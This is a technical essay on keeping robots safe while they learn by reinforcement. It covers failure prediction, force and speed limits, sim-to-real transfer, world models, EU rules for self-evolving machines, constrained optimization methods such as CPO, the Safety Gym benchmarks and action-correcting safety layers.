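Li and colleagues tested learning with failure prediction on a real robot arm in three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds. Over 50 episodes per task, the arm spent an average of 73.1% fewer time steps in failure than with the same learning method without failure prediction. The number of separate accidents may not have fallen by the same proportion.

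The method didn't worsen the robot's learning overall. In four simulated tasks, it reduced the number of episodes with a failure by 43.6% on average, but between about 880 and 3,400 such episodes remained on each task over a million steps. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about how much the policy improves, but it does not limit the number of failures. It also assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability in every state, which a safety proof would need to establish.

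Another difficulty is that someone has to give the robot examples of failure. An operator can easily steer an arm into a wall, but nobody can record a heavy machine hitting people to teach it to avoid them. A simulator could supply such examples if it reproduced the accident accurately enough.

### What each kind of protection covers

These experiments combine several kinds of protection, which fail in different ways.

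| Protection | What it helps prevent | Human time | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and position (Gu and colleagues) | Fast movements and leaving a set region | Setting up the limits | Damage inside the region |
| Soft motors or a force limit (Haarnoja and colleagues, Luo and colleagues) | Hard impacts and excessive pushing | Choosing the settings | Falls, drops and wrong movements |
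| Average tilt limit (Ha and colleagues) | Many of the falls | Almost none during training | Any particular fall |
| Human takeover (Luo and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | Failures that a person sees coming | Constant attention | Failures too fast or subtle to catch |
| Small changes to a frozen policy (Su and colleagues) | Wild early exploration | Demonstrations, instructions and resets | Mistakes of the original policy, and small but harmful changes |
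| Failure prediction and recovery (Li and colleagues) | Failures like the recorded ones | 30 to 60 minutes of examples per task | Unfamiliar failures, or states where recovery fails |

The limits on speed, position and force are the most reliable safeguards because they don't depend on what the policy has learned. They apply from the first action, as long as the sensors and controllers work. But they cover only simple quantities. A force that is acceptable for plugging in a cable can break a memory card, and a limit on the hand's position doesn't stop the hand from dropping something.

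Some tasks also rule out certain protections. The Jenga and pan-flipping tasks needed fast movements, so Luo and colleagues had the policy command forces directly, without the spring-like controller and its limit. They also considered live corrections impractical for the Jenga task and did not use them. The fastest movements therefore had the least protection, although the worst likely outcome was a fallen tower.

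### From light arms to heavy machines

Unproven methods are tolerable for a light arm in a fenced cell mainly because the fence keeps people away from the arm, even if engineers are completely wrong about the policy. A bad action can damage only the robot and the objects around it. Engineers can estimate the cost of that damage, and may reasonably decide that an hour of useful learning is worth a few broken parts.

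Mass also makes a great difference. A 6 kg robot walking at 0.32 metres a second, the speed Minitaur reached, has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. Kendall and colleagues' 500 kg car had about 1,900 joules at 10 km/h, over 6,000 times as much, even though it was very light for a car and moving very slowly.

A force limit that works well for a light arm can even make a heavy machine more dangerous. A machine of mass m moving at speed v needs a distance of

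mv² / (2F)

to stop with a braking force F. At 1 metre a second and with a limit of 100 newtons, a 5 kg machine stops within 2.5 cm, but a 500 kg machine needs 2.5 metres. Engineers could allow the heavy machine to brake harder, but a machine that has to lift 50 kg also needs about 500 newtons just to do its job. A limit that permits useful work may then permit injury.

Legged robots are also harder to stop safely, since a standing robot may collapse onto someone nearby when its motors are switched off. Humanoids have so far learned to walk mainly in simulation, where a fall can't hurt anyone.

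Heavy machines can also have fences, speed limits and human operators, and a company could let one practise in an empty yard. But these experiments don't show that a few dozen failures during practice would be acceptable with a heavy machine. The experiments were reasonable because the robots were fenced off and their failures did little harm, and neither is true of a machine that has to learn while working near people.

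### Is a supervisor and a good starting policy enough?

Practitioners can make a strong case that robots don't always need a proof of safety to learn on their own hardware. Without one, HIL-SERL improved its policy until people spent no time correcting the robot, BEE made large gains within 90 episodes, and PARTS did so on two tasks within half an hour of practice. If the robot starts with sensible behaviour and can change it only slightly, and a person can stop it, a proof may add too little protection to justify the effort.

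The main reply is that people intervene late and inconsistently. The evidence for inconsistency is fairly good. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the operator's corrections on the charger task, its success rate fell from 90% to 63%. They also found that BEE did worse when it learned directly from the raw corrections. Some of the variation may come from differences between situations rather than careless operators, but it still makes corrections hard to learn from.

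Inconsistent corrections are mostly a problem for learning. Two operators may move an arm away from a wall in different directions and both prevent the collision. Late corrections matter more for safety, but there is less evidence about them. Zhao and colleagues measured how much corrections varied but not how quickly operators made them. An operator who waits until the robot is about to fail can still react in time when an arm moves slowly towards a socket, but perhaps not when a heavy arm swings towards someone.

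The supervisor also has to be present for as long as the robot learns. In BEE and PARTS, the robot learned in dedicated practice sessions, and its policy stayed fixed in the tests that followed. An hour of an operator's time is well spent on a skill that a factory may use for years. A robot that kept learning while working in a warehouse or a home would need someone watching it throughout, including during the long stretches when nothing goes wrong and it is hardest to stay attentive.

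## Training in simulation and freezing the policy

The strongest objection to the case for safe online learning is that a robot can finish learning before it works near people, so nobody needs to watch it learn. The policy trains in a simulator, where it can crash, until it performs well. Engineers then stop updating it and run the frozen policy on the real machine. If the result is good enough, premise 2 is false, because the machine doesn't have to learn while it operates.

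Training in simulation is already the normal approach for legged robots. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, and reports that nearly all modern locomotion research starts in simulation.

### How the procedure works

The main difficulty is that a simulator is only a model of the world. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* expresses this with two equations:

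simulator: x′ = f_sim(x, u, e)

reality: x′ = f_real(x, u)

Here x is the machine's state, u is the action, x′ is the next state, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass. The gap between simulation and reality is the difference between the simulator's x′ and the real machine's x′.

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, used a typical procedure to reduce this gap for a one-eighth-scale race car:

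1. They fitted the simulator to the car. An expert drove the real car for 36 minutes, and a program adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the recorded motion.
2. They modelled the actuators, the parts that carry out commands. A steering motor takes time to reach the angle δ_ref that the policy asks for, so the simulated angle δ changed at the rate (δ_ref − δ)/T. If T is 0.1 seconds, the wheels cover 63% of the commanded change in the first 0.1 seconds.
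3. They varied the physics, a technique called domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the program multiplied the tyre friction by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.02.
4. They ran 400 simulated cars in parallel, for a total of 120 million steps. At 0.05 seconds per step, that is about 69 days of driving.
5. They put the finished policy on the real car without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer.

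A policy trained without the actuator model steered too late on the real car, and its best lap took 6.43 seconds instead of 5.56.

Humanoids usually need more variation. Seo and colleagues varied the robot's mass, its motor-controller gains, the friction and the delay before an action took effect. They also pushed the simulated robot every 5 to 10 seconds. But too much variation makes a policy overcautious. As Czechmanowski and colleagues increased the variation in friction, their car strayed less from the track but lapped more slowly.

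Engineers often have to repeat the procedure. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which a policy fails on the hardware, engineers correct the simulator, and training starts again. Some failures therefore still happen on the real machine, but they come from a finished policy running without exploration noise.

### Drones, cars and humanoids

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that learned to race a drone in simulation and then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The policy did not learn in flight, although the team used data from real flights to correct the simulator before the final training. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) calls Swift the first system to outperform champion drone pilots.

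The small race car competed against an expert who had come fifth in a Polish championship for radio-controlled cars. It also competed against model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the car to plan a few seconds ahead and replans at every step. Each drove 20 laps. The off-track error below combines how far the car left the track with how long it stayed outside.

| Driver | Fastest clean lap | Average lap | Off-track error per lap |
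|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.0022 m·s |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 s | 0.0008 m·s |
| Human expert | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 0.0197 m·s |

The learned policy clearly beat the human, who had only two hours to practise on an unusually slippery surface. Its average lead over MPC was 0.036 seconds, which could be chance, since lap times typically varied by 0.1 seconds or more. MPC also stayed closer to the track. The test was easier than real driving because the car raced on the one track it had trained for, and cameras around the room measured its exact position.

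Simulation can also prepare a policy for emergencies that would be dangerous to practise in a real car. Ilie and colleagues trained a policy to race by drifting, then to recover from a loss of control. In simulation, it recovered from 109 of 294 starting states, many of them extreme, while a standard path-following controller that could only steer recovered from 38. On a one-tenth-scale car, the policy recovered half the time from a difficult state from which the standard controller never recovered. These results weaken the argument that a car must learn on the road to cope with a sudden loss of grip, though the policy still failed in most of the simulated cases.

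Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a walking policy on years of data, which thousands of simulated humanoids produced in a few hours. Ten of the company's real robots then walked with that policy, without any adjustments. Figure did not report how often they fell.

### Learning inside a learned model

The fastest recent methods add a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, trained one on data from a physics simulator. The program then improves the policy on short imagined runs of H steps, to maximise

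J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(ŝ_H) ]

Here ŝ_H is the last imagined state, and V is a critic's estimate of the return after it. PPO has to try many actions to estimate which changes would help. With a world model, the program can calculate through the network how a small change in each action would affect J.

After three hours of training on one graphics processor (GPU), the policy copied human motions better than an earlier controller that had trained for seven days on 128 GPUs. The policy also worked on a physical humanoid. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) and *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) then cut training times for smaller tasks to a few minutes or less.

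| Method | Task | Training time | GPUs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Walk on rough ground | 15 min | 1 | Real robots |
| Liao and colleagues | Copy a large library of motions | 3 h | 1 | Real robot |
| Chen | Copy 40 motion clips | 3.4 min | 1 | Simulated robot |
| Bohlinger and Peters | Copy 40 motion clips | 0.86 min | 4 | Simulated robot |
| Bohlinger and Peters | Walk on rough ground | 0.77 min | 4 | Simulated robot |

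The times are not strictly comparable, because the targets differ and Bohlinger and Peters exclude start-up, which can take up to about three minutes. But training is now fast enough that engineers might respond to a change in a robot by measuring it, correcting the simulator and training a new policy the same day. This would avoid experiments on the robot, though the engineers would need to know what had changed.

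A learned model also introduces its own errors. Dang and Edelkamp (2026), in *Trust What Repeats*, changed a policy's actions in the direction that the world model predicted would increase return, then measured the effect in the physics simulator. For runs with gradients below the median size, the measured change in return was 96% of the predicted change. For runs with gradients more than 30 times the median, it was at most 1%. With the original method, these runs were about 0.5% of the total but made up 22% of the summed gradient size, so a few false predictions could strongly influence learning. Limiting each run's gradient to 10 times the median reduced the problem.

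A world model can also learn from recordings of a real robot. In Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, one network predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a short sequence of actions, and another scores how close each image is to success. The advantage of the sequence is the average score of the H predicted images minus the score of the current one:

A = (1/H) Σ V(ôₖ) − V(o)

The policy learns which actions lead to a high advantage without new practice on the real robot. The table compares the results with imitation and with RECAP, a method that learns from stored data.

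| Real task | Imitation | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort bricks on a moving conveyor | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Pack a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Close a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

These gains on tasks with soft or moving objects are large, but RISE still depended on recordings of real experience, including failed attempts and human corrections. In a separate test on brick sorting, the success rate fell from 50% to 5% when the share of recordings in the training data was cut from 60% to 10%. Preparing the image model for each task took about three days on eight powerful GPUs. Yang and colleagues also warn that the model can predict physically impossible events in rare situations, which makes it least reliable for the unusual accidents that matter most for safety.

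### Vedder's forecast and the case for real experience

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects most robots to learn in simulation. He argues from the history of language models, which first imitated human text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. Robots are still mostly at the imitation stage. They have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, and having people steer real robots to produce examples is expensive (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

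Vedder thinks imitation alone will not make robots reliable, and that people cannot keep correcting them on every new task. He is highly confident that reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built from real scenes will solve both problems. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version of this method, in which the company records a real task, rebuilds it as a simulation and varies the objects, lighting and physics. The company says that policies trained this way work on several kinds of real robot, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better on hardware. These claims support Vedder's view, but they come from a company developing the technology.

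The comparison with language models is imperfect because a program can check a mathematical answer the same way during and after training, whereas a simulated grasp only approximates a real one. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that Figure's approach worked for walking but works less well for many other tasks.

Sergey Levine, of the company Physical Intelligence, puts more weight on real experience. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that once robots are useful enough to sell, they will collect experience at work and use it to improve. Training on hardware can be effective, but the results depend on the method. *RAPID* (2026) reports that about an hour of further training per task, including online reinforcement learning, raised a real humanoid's average success rate on four tasks from 20.5% to 89.7%. In tests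 by Yang and colleagues, two other forms of online reinforcement learning reduced success at brick sorting from 35% to 10%.

Levine does not think robots should start learning from scratch in people's homes. In a 2023 interview with Imbue, he said a robot that did so would probably "wave its arm around, break your window, then break all your dishes" and then break itself.

Vedder and Levine disagree less about safety than they seem to. A robot can collect experience at work while running a frozen policy, as Wayve's cars do, so Levine's prediction doesn't imply that the robot has to try risky actions near people.

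### What simulators leave out

Contact is hard to simulate because tiny errors can decide the outcome. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) tested a simulation-trained policy with the table 6 mm higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With the same policy, a flexible gripper raised the success rate to 63.3% and reduced safety stops to 16.7%. Better hardware can thus make up for some simulator errors.

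Whole-body tasks have similar problems. *HuGo* (2026) tested control programs trained in simulation on a real humanoid. The best ones worked about as well as they had in simulation, but others succeeded less often, mainly because the robot's contacts and movements differed from the simulated ones.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate because their shape changes as the robot handles them. World Labs acknowledges that simple models cannot fully capture how cables and packaging deform. Human behaviour poses a different problem, because no physical law determines whether a pedestrian will stop, run or reach for the robot. A simulator needs some rule for how people act, and a policy can learn to rely on that rule even where real people don't follow it.

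The machine also changes. Ilie and colleagues note that their car handled differently as its battery drained and its tyres wore down, so they varied the most important tyre settings in training. They usually varied them by about 5% and never by more than 15%, which would not have covered a tyre that had lost 30% of its grip.

### Adapting without changing the weights

A frozen policy can still adjust to some changes if it has a memory. For example, a policy that receives a record of recent movements can estimate the track's grip from how the car has responded. Czechmanowski and colleagues' policy had no memory, so it could not estimate the grip on a given day, and extra variation in training only made it more cautious.

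Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe one way to train such a policy, called rapid motor adaptation (RMA). In simulation, a "teacher" knows the hidden conditions e, such as friction and terrain. One network compresses them into a short list of numbers, z = m(e), and the policy chooses its action from the robot's state and z. A real robot cannot measure e directly, so a "student" network learns to estimate z from recent sensor readings h:

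minimise ‖g(h) − z‖²

Suppose the robot steps onto ice and its foot slides further than usual. The estimate g(h) moves towards values associated with low friction in training, and the policy switches to steps that worked on slippery ground. When the robot reaches dry ground, the estimate changes back. These changes can happen within a few steps, while all the weights stay fixed.

The policy itself never changes, so this isn't online learning. The robot needs no exploration noise and cannot forget old skills through a bad update. For changes that engineers can foresee, such as a slippery floor or a heavier load, this approach is probably better than learning on the machine. But the student can only recognise conditions like those in its training. If no simulated robot had a broken joint, the estimate may be meaningless when a real joint breaks.

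### A frozen policy has no guarantee either

Freezing a policy stops harmful updates, but the policy may already contain a dangerous mistake. Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Training doesn't guarantee even that, because it tries only a sample of possible situations. Ilie and colleagues note that no formal guarantee is available for a learned controller, so they compared theirs by experiment.

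A policy that does well in simulation can still fail on the real machine. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained a second policy for the race car that set the wheel speed directly, instead of its rate of change. It did as well as the first in simulation, but on the real track it often ran more than 20 cm outside the boundary and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

Engineers can build up a test record for a frozen policy. With more training, Liao and colleagues' method had no failures on 129,514 simulated motions. If these were a random sample of the robot's future tasks, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 43,000. That figure applies only to the simulator, and engineers would need many hardware tests to support a similar claim about the real robot. They can also add a filter that checks each action of the finished policy, so such filters are useful even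 for machines that never learn during operation.

### Rules for machines that keep learning

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change after sale. Before selling such a machine, its maker must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour develops. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person approaches, an independent body must assess that system. The Regulation does not cover ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules. It does not ban learning after sale or demand a mathematical proof of safety, but a maker whose robot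 keeps learning has to show that future versions of the policy will stay within limits, which is much harder than testing one frozen policy.

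## Limiting the average number of violations

A robot whose policy keeps changing needs limits that apply to every version of the policy. The most common way to build limits into reinforcement learning is to cap the average cost of violations, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which introduces tests for safe learning methods.

The formal model is a *constrained Markov decision process*. The algorithm still maximises the expected return J(π), but each action also has a cost c, and the expected discounted total of these costs must stay within a limit d:

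C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

With a separate limit on violations, the designer no longer has to decide how much reward to subtract for each violation, which is hard to get right. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The robot largely ignored the safe area when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when the penalty was 5.

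In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that a designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty will produce the desired level of safety. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

### A price on violations

The *Lagrangian method* replaces the fixed penalty with a price λ that the program adjusts as it learns:

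1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost C.
2. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)), where α sets the size of the adjustment.
3. Improve the policy's reward minus λ times its cost, then return to step 1.

Suppose a car may leave its lane at most twice per drive on average, so d = 2 (ignoring discounting). Let α be 0.1 and let the price start at zero. The first policy drives fast, earns a reward of 10 and leaves the lane seven times per drive. The new price is

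λ = 0 + 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 0.5

Slower driving would earn 8 and leave the lane once. At a price of zero, fast driving was better, by 10 to 8. At a price of 0.5, slow driving is better, by 7.5 to 6.5, so the policy starts to slow down. If the next policy leaves the lane four times per drive, the price rises again:

λ = 0.5 + 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.7

Once the car averages fewer than two departures, the price starts to fall.

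In this example, the penalty rises only because the car has already broken the limit. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method is guaranteed to meet the limit only with its final policy. A high starting penalty can help. With a penalty of 1,000, their simplest robot stayed within the limit, but it could lose a lot of reward. The penalty can also adjust too slowly as the robot learns. The four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, and then its violations jumped before the penalty had risen enough.

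### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training. CPO calculates a new price at each update and allows the policy to change only slightly. Starting from the current policy πₖ, it looks for a new policy π that will

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

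and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

A is the reward advantage, as in PPO. A_C is the cost advantage, which is how much more cost an action leads to than the current policy would on average. The second line therefore predicts the new policy's cost from data the current policy collected. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such predictions have the correct value and slope at the current policy. They become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

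The third line keeps the new policy within a *trust region* around the current one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's cost:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once ε reaches about 0.07. A change of one fourteenth of a violation in a single state can be enough to reach that value. The proof also assumes that the program solves the update exactly, whereas real software uses approximations and samples.

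CPO did much better in practice than this bound suggests. On simulated robots, it kept the average cost close to the limit for most of training, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

### What an average allows

A policy can meet an average limit and still crash. If the limit is an average of 0.01 crashes per episode, a policy that crashes once in 100 episodes meets it exactly, and the limit does not require the algorithm to make the policy any safer. If each drive is an episode, a car that made ten drives a day would crash about every ten days.

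Discounting can make the limit weaker still. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500, which is 50 seconds into a drive at ten actions a second, adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the discounted cost. A car that crashed then in every episode would also meet the limit of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by adding up costs without discounting, as Ray and colleagues did in their tests.

A very small undiscounted limit does restrict how many episodes can contain a violation. If a policy averages at most 0.01 violations per episode, at most 1% of its episodes can contain one, because each of those episodes adds at least one violation to the total. A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode gives no such guarantee. The policy could violate the constraint 25 times in every episode, or at every step of one episode in 40.

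### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues used that limit of 25 in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 to compare safe learning methods. Three robots (a simple point-like one, a wheeled one and a four-legged one) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangers such as hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Each combination of robot and task came in three levels of difficulty. The easiest level had no dangers, and the other two gave 18 tasks with safety constraints. Each step with any unsafe contact counted as 1 toward the limit.

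Ray and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO without a cost limit, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. They measured the final policy's reward and how far its cost exceeded the limit. They also measured the cost per step over all of training, which shows how much harm the learning itself would have done. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost during training |
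|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit and cut violations during training by about three quarters, but they lost most of the reward. On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned almost no reward. CPO kept more of the reward but exceeded the limit on nearly every task, which contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attributed this to CPO's approximation errors and thought the new tasks were harder. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that Achiam and colleagues had used as a safety margin.

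OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The benchmark's limit is much less strict, at an average of 25 violations per 1,000 steps. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that averaged exactly the limit would include 250,000 violations. Ray and colleagues concluded that standard methods with neither a model nor a replay buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

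Researchers now mostly use a successor called Safety-Gymnasium, and some apply stricter standards. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the permitted cost to zero for all the methods it compared and reported each policy's probability of being safe. But a method needed only a 50% probability of being safe to qualify as the best on reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark assumes a budget for total cost, which does not match the paper's own use of a safety signal at each step.

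CRAX, the newest of these benchmarks, trains policies up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones by running the simulation on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe learning methods on eight tasks, with 500 million training steps per run and usually ten runs per method. No method was best on every task, and learning safe policies from images remained largely unsolved. The tests kept the limit of 25, so a policy that counts as safe can still violate its constraint in every episode.

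### Staying near the limit throughout training

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to control the average cost at every update, using a method called robust safe gradient flow. Let V be the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so the policy meets the limit when V ≤ 0. At each update, the program starts with the change to the weights that PPO would make. It then finds the closest change ξ that satisfies

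αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The term ∇V·ξ is the predicted rise in cost from the change, and the last term adds a margin for large changes. If V is −10 and α is 0.1, the predicted rise can be at most 1. At V = 0 the predicted cost cannot rise, and above zero it must fall. The program then multiplies ξ by a step size h and adds the result to the weights.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V after t updates satisfies

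Vₜ ≤ (1 − αh)ᵗ V₀ + [1 − (1 − αh)ᵗ] b

V₀ is the value of V for the first policy, and b is an allowance for errors in estimating the cost and its slope. If the first policy meets the limit, no later policy exceeds it by more than b. If the first policy breaks the limit, the excess gradually shrinks to b. Designers who know b can tighten the limit by that amount in advance.

The speed of this improvement depends on α and h. In the drone experiment, α was 0.1 and h was 0.15, so the bound on the initial excess halves in about 46 updates. For a humanoid learning to squat, α was 0.00002 and h was 0.5, so the bound guarantees a reduction of only about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of training. The humanoid did learn to respect its height limit, but the theorem explains little of that success.

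The proof assumes that the cost changes smoothly with the weights, that the steps are small enough, and that a suitable change exists at every update. It also requires enough trial runs of each policy to estimate the cost and its slope. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions on step size and number of runs, and that they have no tight bound on the estimation errors.

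They also extended the theory to limits on the probability of *any* violation in an episode, which is closer to what most people mean by safety. Using that limit directly tended to stall learning, so they instead set a limit on average cost that was meant to imply it. For the humanoid, they aimed for at most a 10% chance of a violation per episode. But they discounted future costs, which weakens the link between the two limits. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps per episode, their formula gives an uninformative upper bound of about 300% on the chance of a violation.

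The practical results are better than the guarantees. In simulation, the method produced far fewer violations than ordinary PPO when a humanoid learned to walk. At squatting, it was safer than both CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, though the right penalty varied greatly between tasks. The finished policies worked on a real humanoid and a small drone without further training. Since neither robot learned on hardware, the experiments show that the method can prepare a policy for a real machine, but not that it can keep the machine safe during learning.

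### The price of a stricter limit

Learning within a strict average limit can take far more practice than learning within a loose one. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes their algorithm needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers are

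SAH³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the cost limit by ε

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. ζ is how far below the limit the safest possible policy can stay. The strict version needs (H/ζ)² times as many episodes. With 100 steps per episode and ζ = 5, that is 400 times as many.

Even the easier version can be impractical on a real machine. With 1,000 states, ten actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 10 billion episodes, which would take more than 3,000 years at ten seconds each. This is a worst-case figure, and many real problems have structure that makes learning faster. But the result covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so it does not directly apply to a car with continuous steering.

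In the strict version, "zero violation" means only that the final policy's *expected* cost is within the limit. That policy chooses at random among all the policies from training, so some of them can exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it. The measure of violations during learning allows the same cancellation. If the limit is 2, a policy with an expected cost of 4 and another with an expected cost of 0 together count as no violation.

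### When an average limit is enough

An average limit suits harm that builds up gradually and can be offset later. Tyre wear is one example, since an hour of hard cornering matters little if the car drives gently for the rest of the week. Energy use is another when the concern is the electricity bill, because a delivery robot that uses 10% too much energy on one trip can use less on the next. But if the concern is an empty battery in the middle of a road, the robot has to stay within its limit on every trip.

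Limiting the average is unsuitable for collisions with people, or for joint torques that would break a robot's arm, because a single violation can do serious harm even if every other run is safe. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that methods based on a cost budget cannot enforce safety at every step. Methods from control engineering can, but they usually need an accurate model of the machine or hand-designed safety functions.

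## Correcting each action one step ahead

To prevent every collision, a program has to check each action before the motors carry it out. Dalal and colleagues added such a check to DDPG in 2018. Their *safety layer* sits between the actor and the motors and predicts how the proposed action will change each quantity that has a limit. If the layer predicts that a quantity will exceed its limit, it replaces the action with the nearest one that keeps the quantity within the limit.

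Let c be the current value of a safety signal, such as a temperature, and C its upper limit. The layer predicts the value after the next step as

c′ ≈ c + g(s)·a

g(s) contains one number for each control, which is how much the signal rises when that control increases by 1. A small neural network calculates these numbers from the state, so the effect of steering can differ between a fast car and a slow one. In any one state, though, doubling the action doubles its predicted effect. Dalal and colleagues fitted the network to recorded transitions before DDPG started to learn.

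### Finding the nearest acceptable action

For a proposed action μ, the layer has to

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

When μ already meets the limit, the answer is μ itself. Otherwise the nearest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit, where c + g·a = C. With two controls, the actions on the limit form a straight line, and the shortest path from μ to that line is perpendicular to it. This is the direction of g, so the answer must be μ − λg for some number λ. Substituting it into c + g·a = C gives

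λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the amount by which the signal would exceed its limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to 0 and leaves the action unchanged.

Take the lane-keeping car that drives at 5 metres a second, chooses ten actions a second and has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Let the signal be its projected position, meaning how far right of the centre it will be in one second if it keeps its present heading. Full steering for 0.1 seconds turns this car by about 3 degrees and shifts its projected position by about 0.25 metres, so g = 0.25. The car is pointing straight ahead, 0.75 metres right of the centre, and the actor proposes a steering command of 0.6 to the right. The predicted position is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90, which is 0.05 too far. The layer therefore calculates

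λ = 0.05 / 0.25² = 0.8

a = 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

With a command of 0.4, the projected position is exactly 0.85.

If there are several limits, the layer calculates λ for each one and applies only the largest correction. This gives the right answer as long as only one limit needs a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding walls, since one wall is usually the closest. It is less reasonable for a car between a parked van and an oncoming lorry, where steering away from one means steering towards the other.

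### No violations, after 1,000 random episodes

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In two tasks, a ball on a line segment or in a cube had to stay close to a moving target. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The program set the ball's velocity directly but could only push the spaceship with its engines. Hitting a wall ended the episode.

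An agent trained with DDPG alone often hit the walls. Dalal and colleagues then penalized it for coming close to them, and tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23 in spaces about 1 unit across. With every width, a significant share of episodes still ended at a wall. The best width varied by task without any clear pattern.

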